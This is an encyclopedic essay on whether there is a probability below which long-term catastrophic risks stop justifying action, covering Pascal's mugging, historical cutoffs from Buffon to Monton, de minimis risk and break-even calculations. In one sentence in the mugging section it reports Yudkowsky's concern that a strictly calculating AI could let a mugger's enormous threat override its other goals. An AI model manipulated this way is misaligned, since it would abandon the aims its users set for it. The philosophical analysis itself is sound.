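# Whether There Is a Probability Below Which Long-Term Catastrophic Risks Stop Justifying Action

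## Expected value, long-term catastrophe and Pascal's mugging

A long-term catastrophic risk is the chance of an event, such as human extinction, whose harm would be largely the loss or damage of the future. People who want more money spent on preventing such events often argue for it by multiplying the probability that an effort will avert the catastrophe by the value of the future it would save. Because that value may be enormous, the product can be large even when the probability is tiny. Critics answer that below some point a probability is too small to count. This dispute in ethics and decision theory (the study of how to choose under uncertainty) matters a great deal for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future often determine what we ought to do.

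There are no past human extinctions from which to estimate a frequency, so the probabilities in this debate are mostly credences, or degrees of belief. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) takes the relevant probability to be roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. In his example, a cave is empty, but you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, so the cave is unsafe in the sense that matters for your decision.

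The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rescue service can either save 10 people for certain or launch a mission with a 1-in-100 chance of saving 2,000 people and a 99-in-100 chance of saving nobody. If each life counts as one unit, the sure rescue has an expected value of 10 and the mission has an expected value of 20 (0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0). Someone who maximises expected value launches the mission, even though it will very probably save no one. If the chance falls to one in a million and the number of people rises to 20 million, the expected value is still 20. The formula has no minimum probability, because a large enough payoff always makes up for a lower chance.

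Philosophers and economists usually state the theory in terms of utility, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. The rule is then to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists unbounded value among the main challenges to it.

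### The argument from large stakes

Bostrom defines existential risks as threats of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war would also prevent all future generations from existing. He believed most people would see the larger difference between peace and the first war.

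Bostrom then estimates how many people those generations could include. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at any one time, about 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion) people could live lives of normal length. Lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million (10⁻⁸), would therefore have an expected gain of 100 million lives. That is a hundred times the gain from a project certain to save a million people today. Bostrom states that the calculation assumes two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists.

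In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare the lives saved per dollar by distributing malaria bednets and by searching for the remaining large asteroids. Bednets, their benchmark for good done now, save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across will hit Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. They assume a 1 per cent chance that such a collision would end humanity, and that warning and preparation would cut that danger by a twentieth. The search would therefore lower the probability of extinction by about one in 300 billion, at a cost of up to $1.2 billion. With 10²⁴ expected future lives, their main estimate, each $100 spent on the search saves 300,000 lives in expectation. With 10¹⁸, it saves 0.3, still more than bednets do. With 10¹⁴, an estimate that leaves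 out space settlement and digital minds, it saves 0.00003, far fewer than bednets do.

On that lowest estimate, Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic example also falls just short of bednets. Only their example of work on the safety of artificial superintelligence still does better, and they call its inputs a matter of judgement rather than hard evidence. They include the lower estimates because they take seriously the complaint that their case might depend entirely on tiny credences in speculative futures. They also say that a controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities may be essential to their case.

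In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts Bostrom's multiplication but finds it misleading. He argues that the reduction of 10⁻⁸ has to be absolute (from 20 per cent to 19.999999 per cent, say) and has to apply to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be no more than one or two in a million, whereas many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15 to 20 per cent. The reduction is therefore huge, though it looked very small. Thorstad's objection is to the number used in the multiplication, so someone could accept it fully and still wonder what to do about a tiny probability that was correctly estimated.

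### The mugger's offer

The standard test of that question is a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's (2007) blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if he does not get it, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is much larger still.

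Yudkowsky agrees that the stranger's story is wildly improbable. But even if its probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. He worries that an artificial intelligence that calculated strictly, with no sense of the absurd, would let the threat override all its other goals. He would not pay the five dollars himself, and would sooner question his grasp of rationality. One explanation he considers is that he ignores sufficiently small probabilities entirely, but he offers no solution to the problem.

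Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a short dialogue with smaller numbers, which makes the steps easier to check. A mugger who has forgotten his gun approaches Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. Pascal maximises expected utility. He values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000, sees no upper limit to how good things can get, and has no aversion to risk and no preference for sooner over later. The mugger claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion to the man both having such powers and keeping any promise he makes.

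Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he puts the odds that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. At those odds, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days has an expected value of one day, which would make the swap fair. The mugger instead offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected value is now 100 days, a net gain of 99, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal could have believed the mugger less as the promises grew. He does this early in the dialogue, when he allows a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money but thinks a return of 2,000 times far less likely. Baumann (2009), in a reply to Bostrom, says the trick is that Pascal has to set his probability before he hears the reward. But if Pascal heard each offer first and divided his probability by a hundred every time the mugger multiplied the promise by a thousand, the expected payoff would still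 grow tenfold.

| Happy days promised | Pascal's credence | Expected days gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10 |
| 10²² | 10⁻²⁰ | 100 |
| 10²⁵ | 10⁻²² | 1,000 |

Pascal ends up a million times more sceptical than he began, yet the offer's expected value is a thousand times higher. Doubt protects him only if his credence falls at least as fast as the promise rises. Yudkowsky's original post gives a reason to think it may not. On one formal version of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis depends on how short its description is. 3↑↑↑↑3 has a very short description, so the mugger can raise the promise by adding another arrow while barely reducing its plausibility.

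In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) have Pascal try a credence that falls fast enough as the promised reward grows. He gives a promise of x days of bliss odds of 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), so his expected gain is always under a millionth of a day, however many days the mugger promises. The mugger then says that his boss has arranged for 2ˣ colleagues to make the same promise silently. If x is 100, the expected total rises to about 10²³ days. Even if Pascal gives the story about the colleagues a further credence of one in 1,000 quadrillion, he can still expect more than 100,000 days. Putting 2ˣ into the denominator fixes the formula, but when the mugger asks him to justify the change, Pascal has trouble finding a reason other than wanting to keep his money.

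Others have proposed a general penalty of this kind. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* describes a version in which the chance that anyone has the power to affect 10ⁿ people is roughly 1 in 10ⁿ, so the mugger gains nothing by making a bigger threat. Yudkowsky had considered a related penalty, on hypotheses that require vast computations, and called it a hack. It would solve the problem, but it would also give him reason to think that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since that universe would take less computing.

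The name of the thought experiment recalls Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A well-known objection is that any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so a rival god who rewards the opposite conduct has the same weight, and it is easy to argue that the two cancel. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal hopes that his mistake lies in the mathematics of infinity, but the mugger assures him that the powers on offer are "strictly finite". Finite rewards do not cancel in the same way. If one act has a very slightly better chance than another of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, the difference in their expected value is astronomical.

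### A mugger who cites the literature

Balfour (2021) wrote a sequel, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, that is meant to be harder to dismiss as a story about magic. A descendant of Pascal is drinking in a pub when a stranger asks him to buy a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity, and that the brewery, which also makes vaccines, is £2 short on its electricity bill. He has brought some reading, including Bostrom's 2013 paper, and it persuades Pascal that ten quadrillion people may live in the future if humanity survives.

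He gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the claim about the brewery one in a million. Together they give a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion lives, which is worth ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out later anyway, which reduces the figure to a tenth of a life. With 20,000 days in a life, that is still 2,000 days for the price of a beer (the dialogue mistakenly has 200), and he buys the pint.

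This mugger takes the stakes from published estimates, so unlike Bostrom's mugger he cannot raise them at will. If Pascal's credence had been a million times lower, the pint would have been worth a few minutes of life and he could have kept his £2. Balfour's more troubling claim is that after the purchase Pascal will face a mugging at every waking moment, with no mugger present, because every ordinary action has some minute chance of bringing about or preventing the end of humanity. Driving to one grocery shop might lead to a collision with an envoy who is about to conclude a peace treaty. The other shop has bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader in a rash mood. Pascal suggests treating such chances as equal, since nobody could work them out. The mugger replies that they are very unlikely to be exactly equal, and that the smallest difference, multiplied by ten quadrillion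 lives, outweighs everything else about the choice. The only way out he mentions is to stop maximising expected value, and he says he was joking. Balfour concludes that this mugging is more insidious than Bostrom's, because it needs only plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about everyday acts.

Not every argument about extinction is a Pascal's mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry points out that the term fits only where the stakes are very high and the probability is also very small, though people sometimes use it for high stakes alone. Bostrom reports that those who have examined the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, a judgement he describes as heavily subjective. That probability is not tiny, though the amount by which a particular effort reduces it may be.

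### Three things that "threshold" can mean

Someone who says that a probability is below the threshold for action may mean that it is below a cutoff, a fixed probability under which a possibility gets no weight, however large the stakes. If the cutoff were one in a trillion, for example, a one-in-ten-trillion chance of saving humanity would get no weight, whether the future would hold 10¹⁴ lives or 10²⁴.

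They may instead mean a break-even probability, the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe at which an action's expected benefit equals the good its resources would otherwise do. It is calculated by dividing that forgone good by the value at stake. If a prevention programme uses resources that would otherwise save 1,000 people for certain, and the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, the programme breaks even when it lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the reduction must be a hundred times larger. The fair swap in Bostrom's dialogue is a similar break-even point, with a payoff in place of a catastrophe. One happy day is exchanged for a one in 10 quadrillion chance of 10 quadrillion happy days.

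The threshold may also be a working limit adopted for convenience. An analyst with a week to compare twenty projects might leave out every scenario less likely than one in a billion because she expects that including them wouldn't change the ranking. She can do this without believing that those scenarios count for nothing. If a colleague shows her that one of them would change the ranking, she has reason to put it back.

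People can accept one of these and reject another. A strict maximiser of expected value has no cutoff, but still turns down programmes that fall short of break-even, and may well use a working limit in practice. Someone who believes in a cutoff can calculate break-even points for every risk above it. So two people who both call a risk "too small to act on" may disagree about nearly everything else. You can find out by asking each of them what would change if the stakes were a thousand times larger. Nothing would change for the person applying a cutoff. For the person using break-even, the required probability would fall to a thousandth, and the person using a working limit would have to reconsider what she left out.

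## Numbers proposed as cutoffs and the reasons for them

The oldest proposed cutoffs came out of a puzzle about gambling. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version of the St. Petersburg game in a letter to a colleague. In the standard version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if heads comes on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8), and there are infinitely many outcomes. Someone who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite fee to play once, even though she has a 3-in-4 chance of winning no more than $4.

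### From Bernoulli to Monton

The more famous reply to this puzzle came from Cramér, who wrote to Nicolaus about it in 1728, and from Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli. They said that an extra dollar matters less to people the more money they already have. This solves the original game, but the puzzle returns if the prizes grow fast enough to compensate. Nicolaus had already suggested in 1714 that the problem lay in the probabilities. In a translation quoted in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), he wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they promise a great deal. Unlike Cramér's answer, this one works however large the prizes become, which is why philosophers returned to it when considering Pascal's mugging. Nicolaus gave no number, but he wrote that it was necessary to determine how small a probability must be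 before it counts as nothing.

In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed that people may disregard any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. He based this cutoff on a risk of death that sensible people disregard, the chance that a 56-year-old man who believes he is in good health will die in the next 24 hours. Mortality tables put the odds against this at 10,189 to 1, and such a man doesn't think about it. Buffon called sufficiently improbable outcomes "morally impossible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this derives an "ought" from an "is". Men of 56 do ignore the risk, but this justifies ignoring it only if everyday reactions to risk are always rational, and Buffon gives no reason to think they are.

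It also isn't clear that the man gives his death no weight. He may have nothing to gain by thinking about it, since he can do very little before tomorrow to make it less likely. He would presumably take a free and harmless pill that removed the day's risk. The number also depends on measuring the risk over a single day. Over a year the same odds add up to about 3.5 per cent, or 1 in 28, and it would be careless to ignore that when deciding whether to make a will.

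Condorcet, a French mathematician of the same period, proposed 1 in 144,768. Kosonen explains that this is the difference between a 47-year-old man's probability of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old man's. Condorcet thought a difference that small would not worry anyone. His reasoning resembles Buffon's and has the same weakness, since the daily difference adds up to about 1 in 400 over a year, which a life insurer would charge for. Unlike Buffon's number, however, Condorcet's is a change in risk, which makes it more comparable to the numbers in Bostrom's argument and in Greaves and MacAskill's, which are reductions in the probability of extinction.

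The modern revival is due to the philosopher Bradley Monton, who named the idea Nicolausian discounting after Bernoulli. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that in cases like the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. He would therefore set very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities attached to them. This is an argument for having some cutoff, and it leaves the size open. For the size, as Kosonen reports, Monton consults his own attitudes. He treats a run of at least 50 tails from a fair coin as something with no chance of happening, and so arrives at a cutoff of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. (The chance of 50 tails in a row is about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion and that of 51 is about 1 in 2.3 quadrillion. Taken literally, the round figure would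 exclude only the longer run.)

The last column of this table gives the value of the St. Petersburg game under each cutoff, calculated by naive discounting, the simplest method that Kosonen describes. This means assuming that no outcome with a probability below the cutoff will happen, scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one, and taking the expected value.

| Proposer | Cutoff | Source of the number | Value of the game |
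|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli (1714) | None given | None | Finite, amount unknown |
| Buffon (1777) | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | About $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Difference in the daily chance of death at 47 and at 37 | About $17 |
| Monton (2019) | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row | About $50 |

Buffon's cutoff is 200 billion times higher than Monton's, but the choice between them changes the price of the game by only $37. Each outcome above the cutoff adds $1 to the price. Buffon's cutoff includes the 13th flip (1 in 8,192) but not the 14th (1 in 16,384), so the price is $13. Monton's includes the first 50 flips, so the price is $50. Almost any cutoff would therefore satisfy someone who only wanted a sensible price for the game Bernoulli described.

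The choice of cutoff matters much more once the prizes grow faster than the chances shrink. If each prize is four times the one before ($4, $16, $64 and so on), the game is worth about $16,000 under Buffon's cutoff and more than $2 quadrillion under Monton's. Arguments about the long-term future involve stakes on that scale, so their conclusions depend on the cutoff. Bostrom's reduction of one in 100 million in the risk of extinction, and the one in 300 billion that Greaves and MacAskill attribute to the asteroid search, would both be ignored under Buffon's or Condorcet's cutoff but counted in full under Monton's. In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives the mugger's offer a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, which is below all three cutoffs but only a fifth of Monton's. If he had given it ten times that probability, Monton's cutoff would not have let him ignore the offer.

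### Smith's margin of tolerance

In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith defended ignoring sufficiently small probabilities, without proposing a specific cutoff. He wanted to solve a problem with the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game in which the player wins money if the first heads comes on an odd-numbered flip and pays if it comes on an even-numbered one. The possible outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. Added in that order they come to about 0.69, but in a different order they can come to half that or any other number, and there seems to be no reason to prefer one order. If the player may ignore every outcome below some probability, only finitely many are left, and their sum is the same in any order. The exact cutoff hardly matters here either, since Buffon's gives the game a value of about 0.73 and Monton's about 0.68.

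Under Smith's principle of "rationally negligible probabilities", for any lottery in any decision, there is some probability ε (epsilon) above zero such that the person deciding can ignore outcomes less likely than ε and still be fully rational. His reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, is that no practical norm can demand infinite precision. A carpenter asked to cut a plank two metres long has done the job if she is within a millimetre. Decision theory already has a norm of ignoring outcomes of probability zero. Smith thinks this norm also needs a tolerance, so that people who ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero still comply with it.

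The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Smith claims only that each lottery has a suitable tolerance, ε, not that one value suits them all. A person who used a single value for everything might ignore each of half a million independent one-in-a-million events, even though there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one will happen. A carpenter's tolerance also depends on what the plank is for, so letting ε vary fits the argument well.

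Smith's principle is much weaker than it looks. If a lottery has a finite number of outcomes, one of them is the least likely, and any ε smaller than its probability satisfies Smith's wording without excluding any outcome. The principle therefore has consequences only for games with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St. Petersburg and Pasadena games. The mugger's offer in Bostrom's dialogue has only two outcomes, since he will either honour it or not. To let Pascal ignore the offer, Smith would have to add that ε in this case is at least one in 10 quadrillion, and the argument from precision doesn't supply that figure. Pascal's difficulty comes from multiplying a credence he knows is above zero by the payoff the mugger promises.

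Smith's principle is also only a permission. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who accepts it may still consider every outcome, pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game, and do nothing that the principle counts as irrational. To rule that out, Smith would have to show that people are required to ignore tiny probabilities, and it is hard to see how limits on precision could require anyone to be less precise than she is able to be. (A different defence, in Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, rests on how poorly we know very small probabilities.)

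### Risks of one in a million

Outside philosophy, a risk too small to bother with is usually called a de minimis risk. Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, defines this as a risk so small that one may legitimately ignore it when making a decision. The phrase comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, which means that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Smith notes that ignoring small risks is common in everyday life, that managing risks by this rule is controversial, and that expected utility theory has no place for it.

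Everyday conduct can be evidence against a cutoff as well as for one. In _Most* small probabilities aren’t pascalian_, Gregory Lewis collects examples of people working hard to prevent extremely unlikely things. He had heard people say that working on a risk to humanity they put at only 1 in 1,000 would mean falling for Pascal's wager. He thinks this is a mistake. If a risk is ten times less likely, working on it is ten times less promising, other things being equal, but it shouldn't be dismissed out of hand. He suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place whenever the probability is one in a million or more.

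His main example is the failure of an aircraft engine. His rough figure is one jet engine failure in about 400,000 flight hours, from which he estimates a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a typical flight. (If the rate is per engine, the chance for a two-hour flight on two engines is about 1 in 100,000.) Engine failures that lead to fatal crashes are much rarer. The latest cases he could find were in the 1990s, and he considers one in a million flights a comfortable upper bound. Even so, airliners have more than one engine and can land on the one that is left, pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan what they will do if an engine fails during take-off. Each precaution reduces the chance of a crash on a given flight by a minute amount. Skipping one training session would almost certainly have no consequences, but nobody thinks that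 a pilot who takes the training seriously has fallen for Pascal's mugging.

Lewis makes much the same argument about civil engineering. He guesses that buildings and bridges collapse at a rate of one per million structure-years or less, and points out that the rate is this low because of a great many inspections and design checks, each of which makes very little difference. He also discusses voting. By one estimate, the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. Some people justify voting as a kind of charity, because that small chance is multiplied by the benefit of better government to everyone in the country. If nobody should act on a chance below one in a million, this justification would fail in very large elections, and Lewis doubts that people who vote in them for this reason are irrational.

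These examples count against the two older cutoffs. Buffon's 1 in 10,000 and Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 are both far above the chance that an engine failure will bring down a given flight. An airline that applied either cutoff flight by flight could stop preparing its pilots for that event. The examples don't count against Monton's cutoff, and Lewis doesn't claim that they do. He allows that a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ may call for different treatment, and says that even 10⁻¹⁰ seems "reasonably pascalian" to him.

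One could object that precautions like these require little sacrifice for what they protect. The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes this objection to a similar argument by Greaves and MacAskill, who point out that people wear seatbelts although the risk of dying in a car is only about one in a million for every 500 miles driven. Because putting on a seatbelt takes almost no effort, the essay compares it to picking up a free lottery ticket rather than moving money away from charities that save lives now. That is a fair reply to anyone who infers from seatbelts that we should make enormous sacrifices at such odds, but it doesn't justify a cutoff at one in a million. Below a cutoff, even a trivial sacrifice would be too much, yet people do make trivial sacrifices to avoid such risks, and some larger ones.

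The unit matters more, because the same danger can be above one in a million in one unit and below it in another. Lewis's figures are per flight hour, per flight and per structure-year. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the risk of dying in a car crash at one in a million over 500 miles and about 1 in 100 over a lifetime, and argues that the lifetime figure is the one that justifies a habit of wearing seatbelts. Lewis makes the same point with road crossings, estimating that crossing once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who did it every day for 50 years would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of being seriously injured. He therefore revises his cutoff so that a risk meets it if the probability is at least one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing the risk up. This helps but leaves open which ways are reasonable.

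Lewis's last example, the search for dangerous asteroids, doesn't fit his own line well. He puts the chance of a "planet killer" at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, which is at or below the line, and Greaves and MacAskill's figure is lower still. If he is right that most people are glad someone is looking, then most people accept action on probabilities well under one in a million, at least when the whole planet is at stake. He admits that people may be overdoing some of these precautions, and that slightly laxer airline safety might be worth an extra disaster or two. But in that case, he says, the problem would be that the costs exceed the expected benefits, and a critic could show this with ordinary expected utility theory and no cutoff.

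### Why this number and not another?

The most obvious complaint about any cutoff is that it is arbitrary. Why should Monton's be 1 in 2 quadrillion, rather than 1 in 200 trillion or 1 in 20 quadrillion? The complaint is serious because the value given to a possibility depends so heavily on which side of the cutoff it falls. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, a chance of saving humanity just above Monton's cutoff is worth 500 million lives in expectation, and a chance just below it is worth none. No evidence we are ever likely to have could distinguish the two chances.

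Kosonen, following the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, adds that any cutoff will allow some objectionable gambles, exclude some reasonable ones, or both. Suppose the cutoff is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion and there is no upper limit to how good things can get. Then any certain good, however great, is worse than a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of something sufficiently better. Anyone who finds Pascal's purchase absurd will find this absurd too. But a cutoff high enough to avoid this result would also exclude some risks that pilots and engineers rightly take seriously.

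Monton holds, as Kosonen explains, that the cutoff is "subjective within reason". People don't all have to use the same number, although a cutoff of 1/2 would be irrational and an astronomically small one unreasonable. In decision theory, people don't have to justify preferring tea to coffee, and perhaps they shouldn't have to justify the point at which they stop caring about a chance either. For someone deciding what to pay for a ticket to the St. Petersburg game, her own attitude to long odds seems a good guide.

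But I don't expect her attitude to settle what happens to other people, who would suffer most of the harm from a long-term catastrophe.

Two officials who agreed about all the evidence and the value of every outcome would still disagree about whether to protect everyone on Earth by funding the asteroid search if one used Condorcet's cutoff and the other used Monton's. Nothing they could learn about asteroids would resolve the disagreement. The words "within reason" don't help, because both cutoffs are presumably within reason. If some cutoffs are not, Monton needs to explain where the upper and lower limits of reason lie, which raises the original question again for each limit.

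Another answer is that the cutoff is vague. One grain of sand is not a heap and a million grains are, but nobody concludes that there are no heaps just because no particular grain makes the difference. Similarly, some probabilities might clearly count and others clearly not, with no exact boundary between them. Kosonen thinks that a vague cutoff somewhat reduces the problem of drawing the line in the wrong place. If the cutoff is vague, it matters less why Condorcet chose 144,768 and not 144,769. But the proposals differ by a factor of 200 billion. If some people saw a heap in ten grains of sand and others only in two trillion, we would doubt that they meant the same thing by "heap".

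Even if the cutoff is vague, the official must still either fund the search or not. One option is to reduce the weight of a possibility gradually as its probability falls. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* credits Monton with this suggestion and defends it, arguing that if chances of a certain size are worthless, then slightly larger ones should be almost worthless. This removes the sudden drop from 500 million lives to none, but it still requires a number, because the weight has to reach zero somewhere. If it never does, large enough stakes can always make up for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Lara Buchak's theory, in which one might square the probability before multiplying, so that a chance of 1/8 gets a weight of 1/64. Under that rule, a one-in-100-million chance of saving 10²⁴ lives is still worth 100 million lives. Buchak recognises that bigger prizes bring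 the St. Petersburg paradox back, and according to the encyclopedia she too needs Smith's principle to deal with it.

The most practical defence of a cutoff is that it is a convention that saves effort. Nobody can examine every conceivable danger, and people who tried would get nothing else done. A reader who commented on Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* remembers being afraid, as a child, of breaking an atom by accident and setting off a nuclear explosion. The reader says that without learning to dismiss very small probabilities, they would have put a lot of effort into not moving. Dismissing such probabilities is probably a good rule of thumb, as the reader argues, because people are bad at estimating them. If this is the reason for a cutoff, any round number in a sensible range will do, just as it doesn't matter much which side of the road a country drives on, so the objection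 that the number is arbitrary is much weaker.

But a rule meant to save effort is worth following only while the effort saved is worth more than what might be lost by following it. Suppose an analyst needs a day to look into an unlikely scenario, and her day costs about $400, which could save a tenth of a life if spent on bednets, by Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. Suppose also, generously, that her day's work will prevent the scenario if it would otherwise happen. Then she should skip the scenario only if its probability, multiplied by the number of lives at stake, is less than 0.1.

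| Lives at stake | Probability below which she should skip it |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 10²⁴ | 1 in 10²⁵ |

If her work has only a small chance of helping, every figure in the right-hand column goes up, but the figures still fall as the stakes rise. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the limit in the table is about 50 times lower than Monton's cutoff. So saving effort justifies a working limit that falls as the stakes rise, not a fixed cutoff.

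An analyst who uses a cutoff to save effort can still check whether the stakes are too large for it, because the stakes are often obvious. She needs no research to notice that a claim concerns everyone who will ever live, and she then knows that her usual limit was set for smaller matters. A defender could object that the rule saves no effort if she has to check each time whether it is worth applying, but that is true only of checking the probabilities, which are hard to estimate. Because large stakes are easy to notice, a working limit also gives no protection against Bostrom's mugger. If Pascal tells him that one in 10 quadrillion is too small to be worth thinking about, the mugger only has to raise the stakes by promising more days of life.

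## The break-even probability and the case that no value is special

The limits in the analyst's table fall as the stakes rise because they are break-even probabilities. Suppose an action costs C and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by d, and the catastrophe would destroy value V. The action is worth taking when

d × V > C, which is the same as d > C/V.

The break-even probability is therefore C/V, with both quantities in the same unit, whether dollars, lives or happy days.

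Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and the catastrophe would destroy $1,000 trillion of value. The programme breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. If it lowers the probability by four in a million, its expected benefit is $4 billion and society gains $3 billion. At two in a million society gains $1 billion, and at one in two million it loses $500 million. Halving the reduction in probability halves the benefit, both above and below the break-even point. If the programme cost only $400 million, it would be worth running even at one in two million, but a person whose cutoff was higher than one in two million would reject it at any price.

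A coin toss can be used to test the idea that no probability is special. An official who approves of a programme should presumably also agree to run it only on heads, if the alternative is never to run it. The toss halves both the chance of averting the catastrophe and the expected cost, so the ratio between them stays the same. If the programme goes ahead only after 40 heads in a row, both are about a trillion times smaller. An official who accepts 39 tosses but refuses the fortieth has to explain what changed. This argument doesn't show that she should spend a large, certain sum for a minute chance of averting the catastrophe, which is much harder to accept.

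Governments and charities also have limited budgets, so a programme can exceed the break-even probability C/V and still be a worse use of money than another. If one programme lowers the risk by two in a million and another lowers it by ten in a million at the same cost, the money should go to the second. Yudkowsky, who devised the mugging, reasons this way about real threats to humanity. He refuses to justify work on them by multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts, because he expects that anyone who finds a tiny chance of affecting the world's fate could find a larger chance of an equally large effect elsewhere. This is a good reason to reject most long shots, but it would no longer apply if the better options ran out.

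### Asking for a value of n

Someone who thinks effort should stop below a fixed probability ought to be able to name it. In an online forum discussion about whether to keep working to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence if the chance of success was extremely low, one participant said that the comparison with Pascal's mugging was entirely appropriate at such odds. A second participant restated this as the claim that humanity should stop trying to save itself once the probability of success is below n per cent, and asked for a rough value of n. Without a number, the two might not disagree. The second participant might reply to a threshold of one in a million that the odds were much better than that, and to a threshold of one in fifty that it was far too early to give up.

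The critic answered about 1 in 1,000, and offered to withdraw the objection if the chance was above 1 per cent. The critic's rule was to start giving a chance less weight when one would expect to see an event that extreme less than once in a lifetime or, for altruistic decisions, less than once in human history. The critic didn't explain how to get from human history to 1 in 1,000. Two of the three reasons given for the rule were that people overestimate unlikely events brought to their attention and have no experience of judging enormous values. Those are reasons to use a lower d and a lower V before multiplying. The third was a reluctance to give up most of the value in the typical case for the sake of an unlikely one, which does conflict with maximising expected value.

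The critic also did a calculation that didn't involve n. Spending $10 billion to lower the chance of 10 billion deaths by 1 in 10,000 saves a million lives in expectation, at $10,000 each. Malaria charities save lives for less, so the spending is a poor choice for anyone who doesn't think it a loss if future people never exist. If it cost a tenth as much, it would be a good choice. Another participant said that if artificial intelligence were the only danger, people should of course work on it however low the odds, but that humanity also faces dangers it has a better chance of averting. Both arguments compare uses of money and effort, and neither depends on a minimum probability.

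### Counting only people alive today

Using the formula in dollars requires a dollar value for a life, which governments already have. Officials ask people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or infer it from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

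For a catastrophe that would kill all 330 million people in the United States, V is $3.3 quadrillion at an illustrative $10 million per life. A $1 billion programme then breaks even if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by about 3 in 10 million. Although Americans own far less than $3.3 quadrillion, the programme would cost each of them only about $3 and lower their risk of death by 3 in 10 million. On the driving figures that Greaves and MacAskill use, that reduction equals the risk of dying on a 150-mile car journey.

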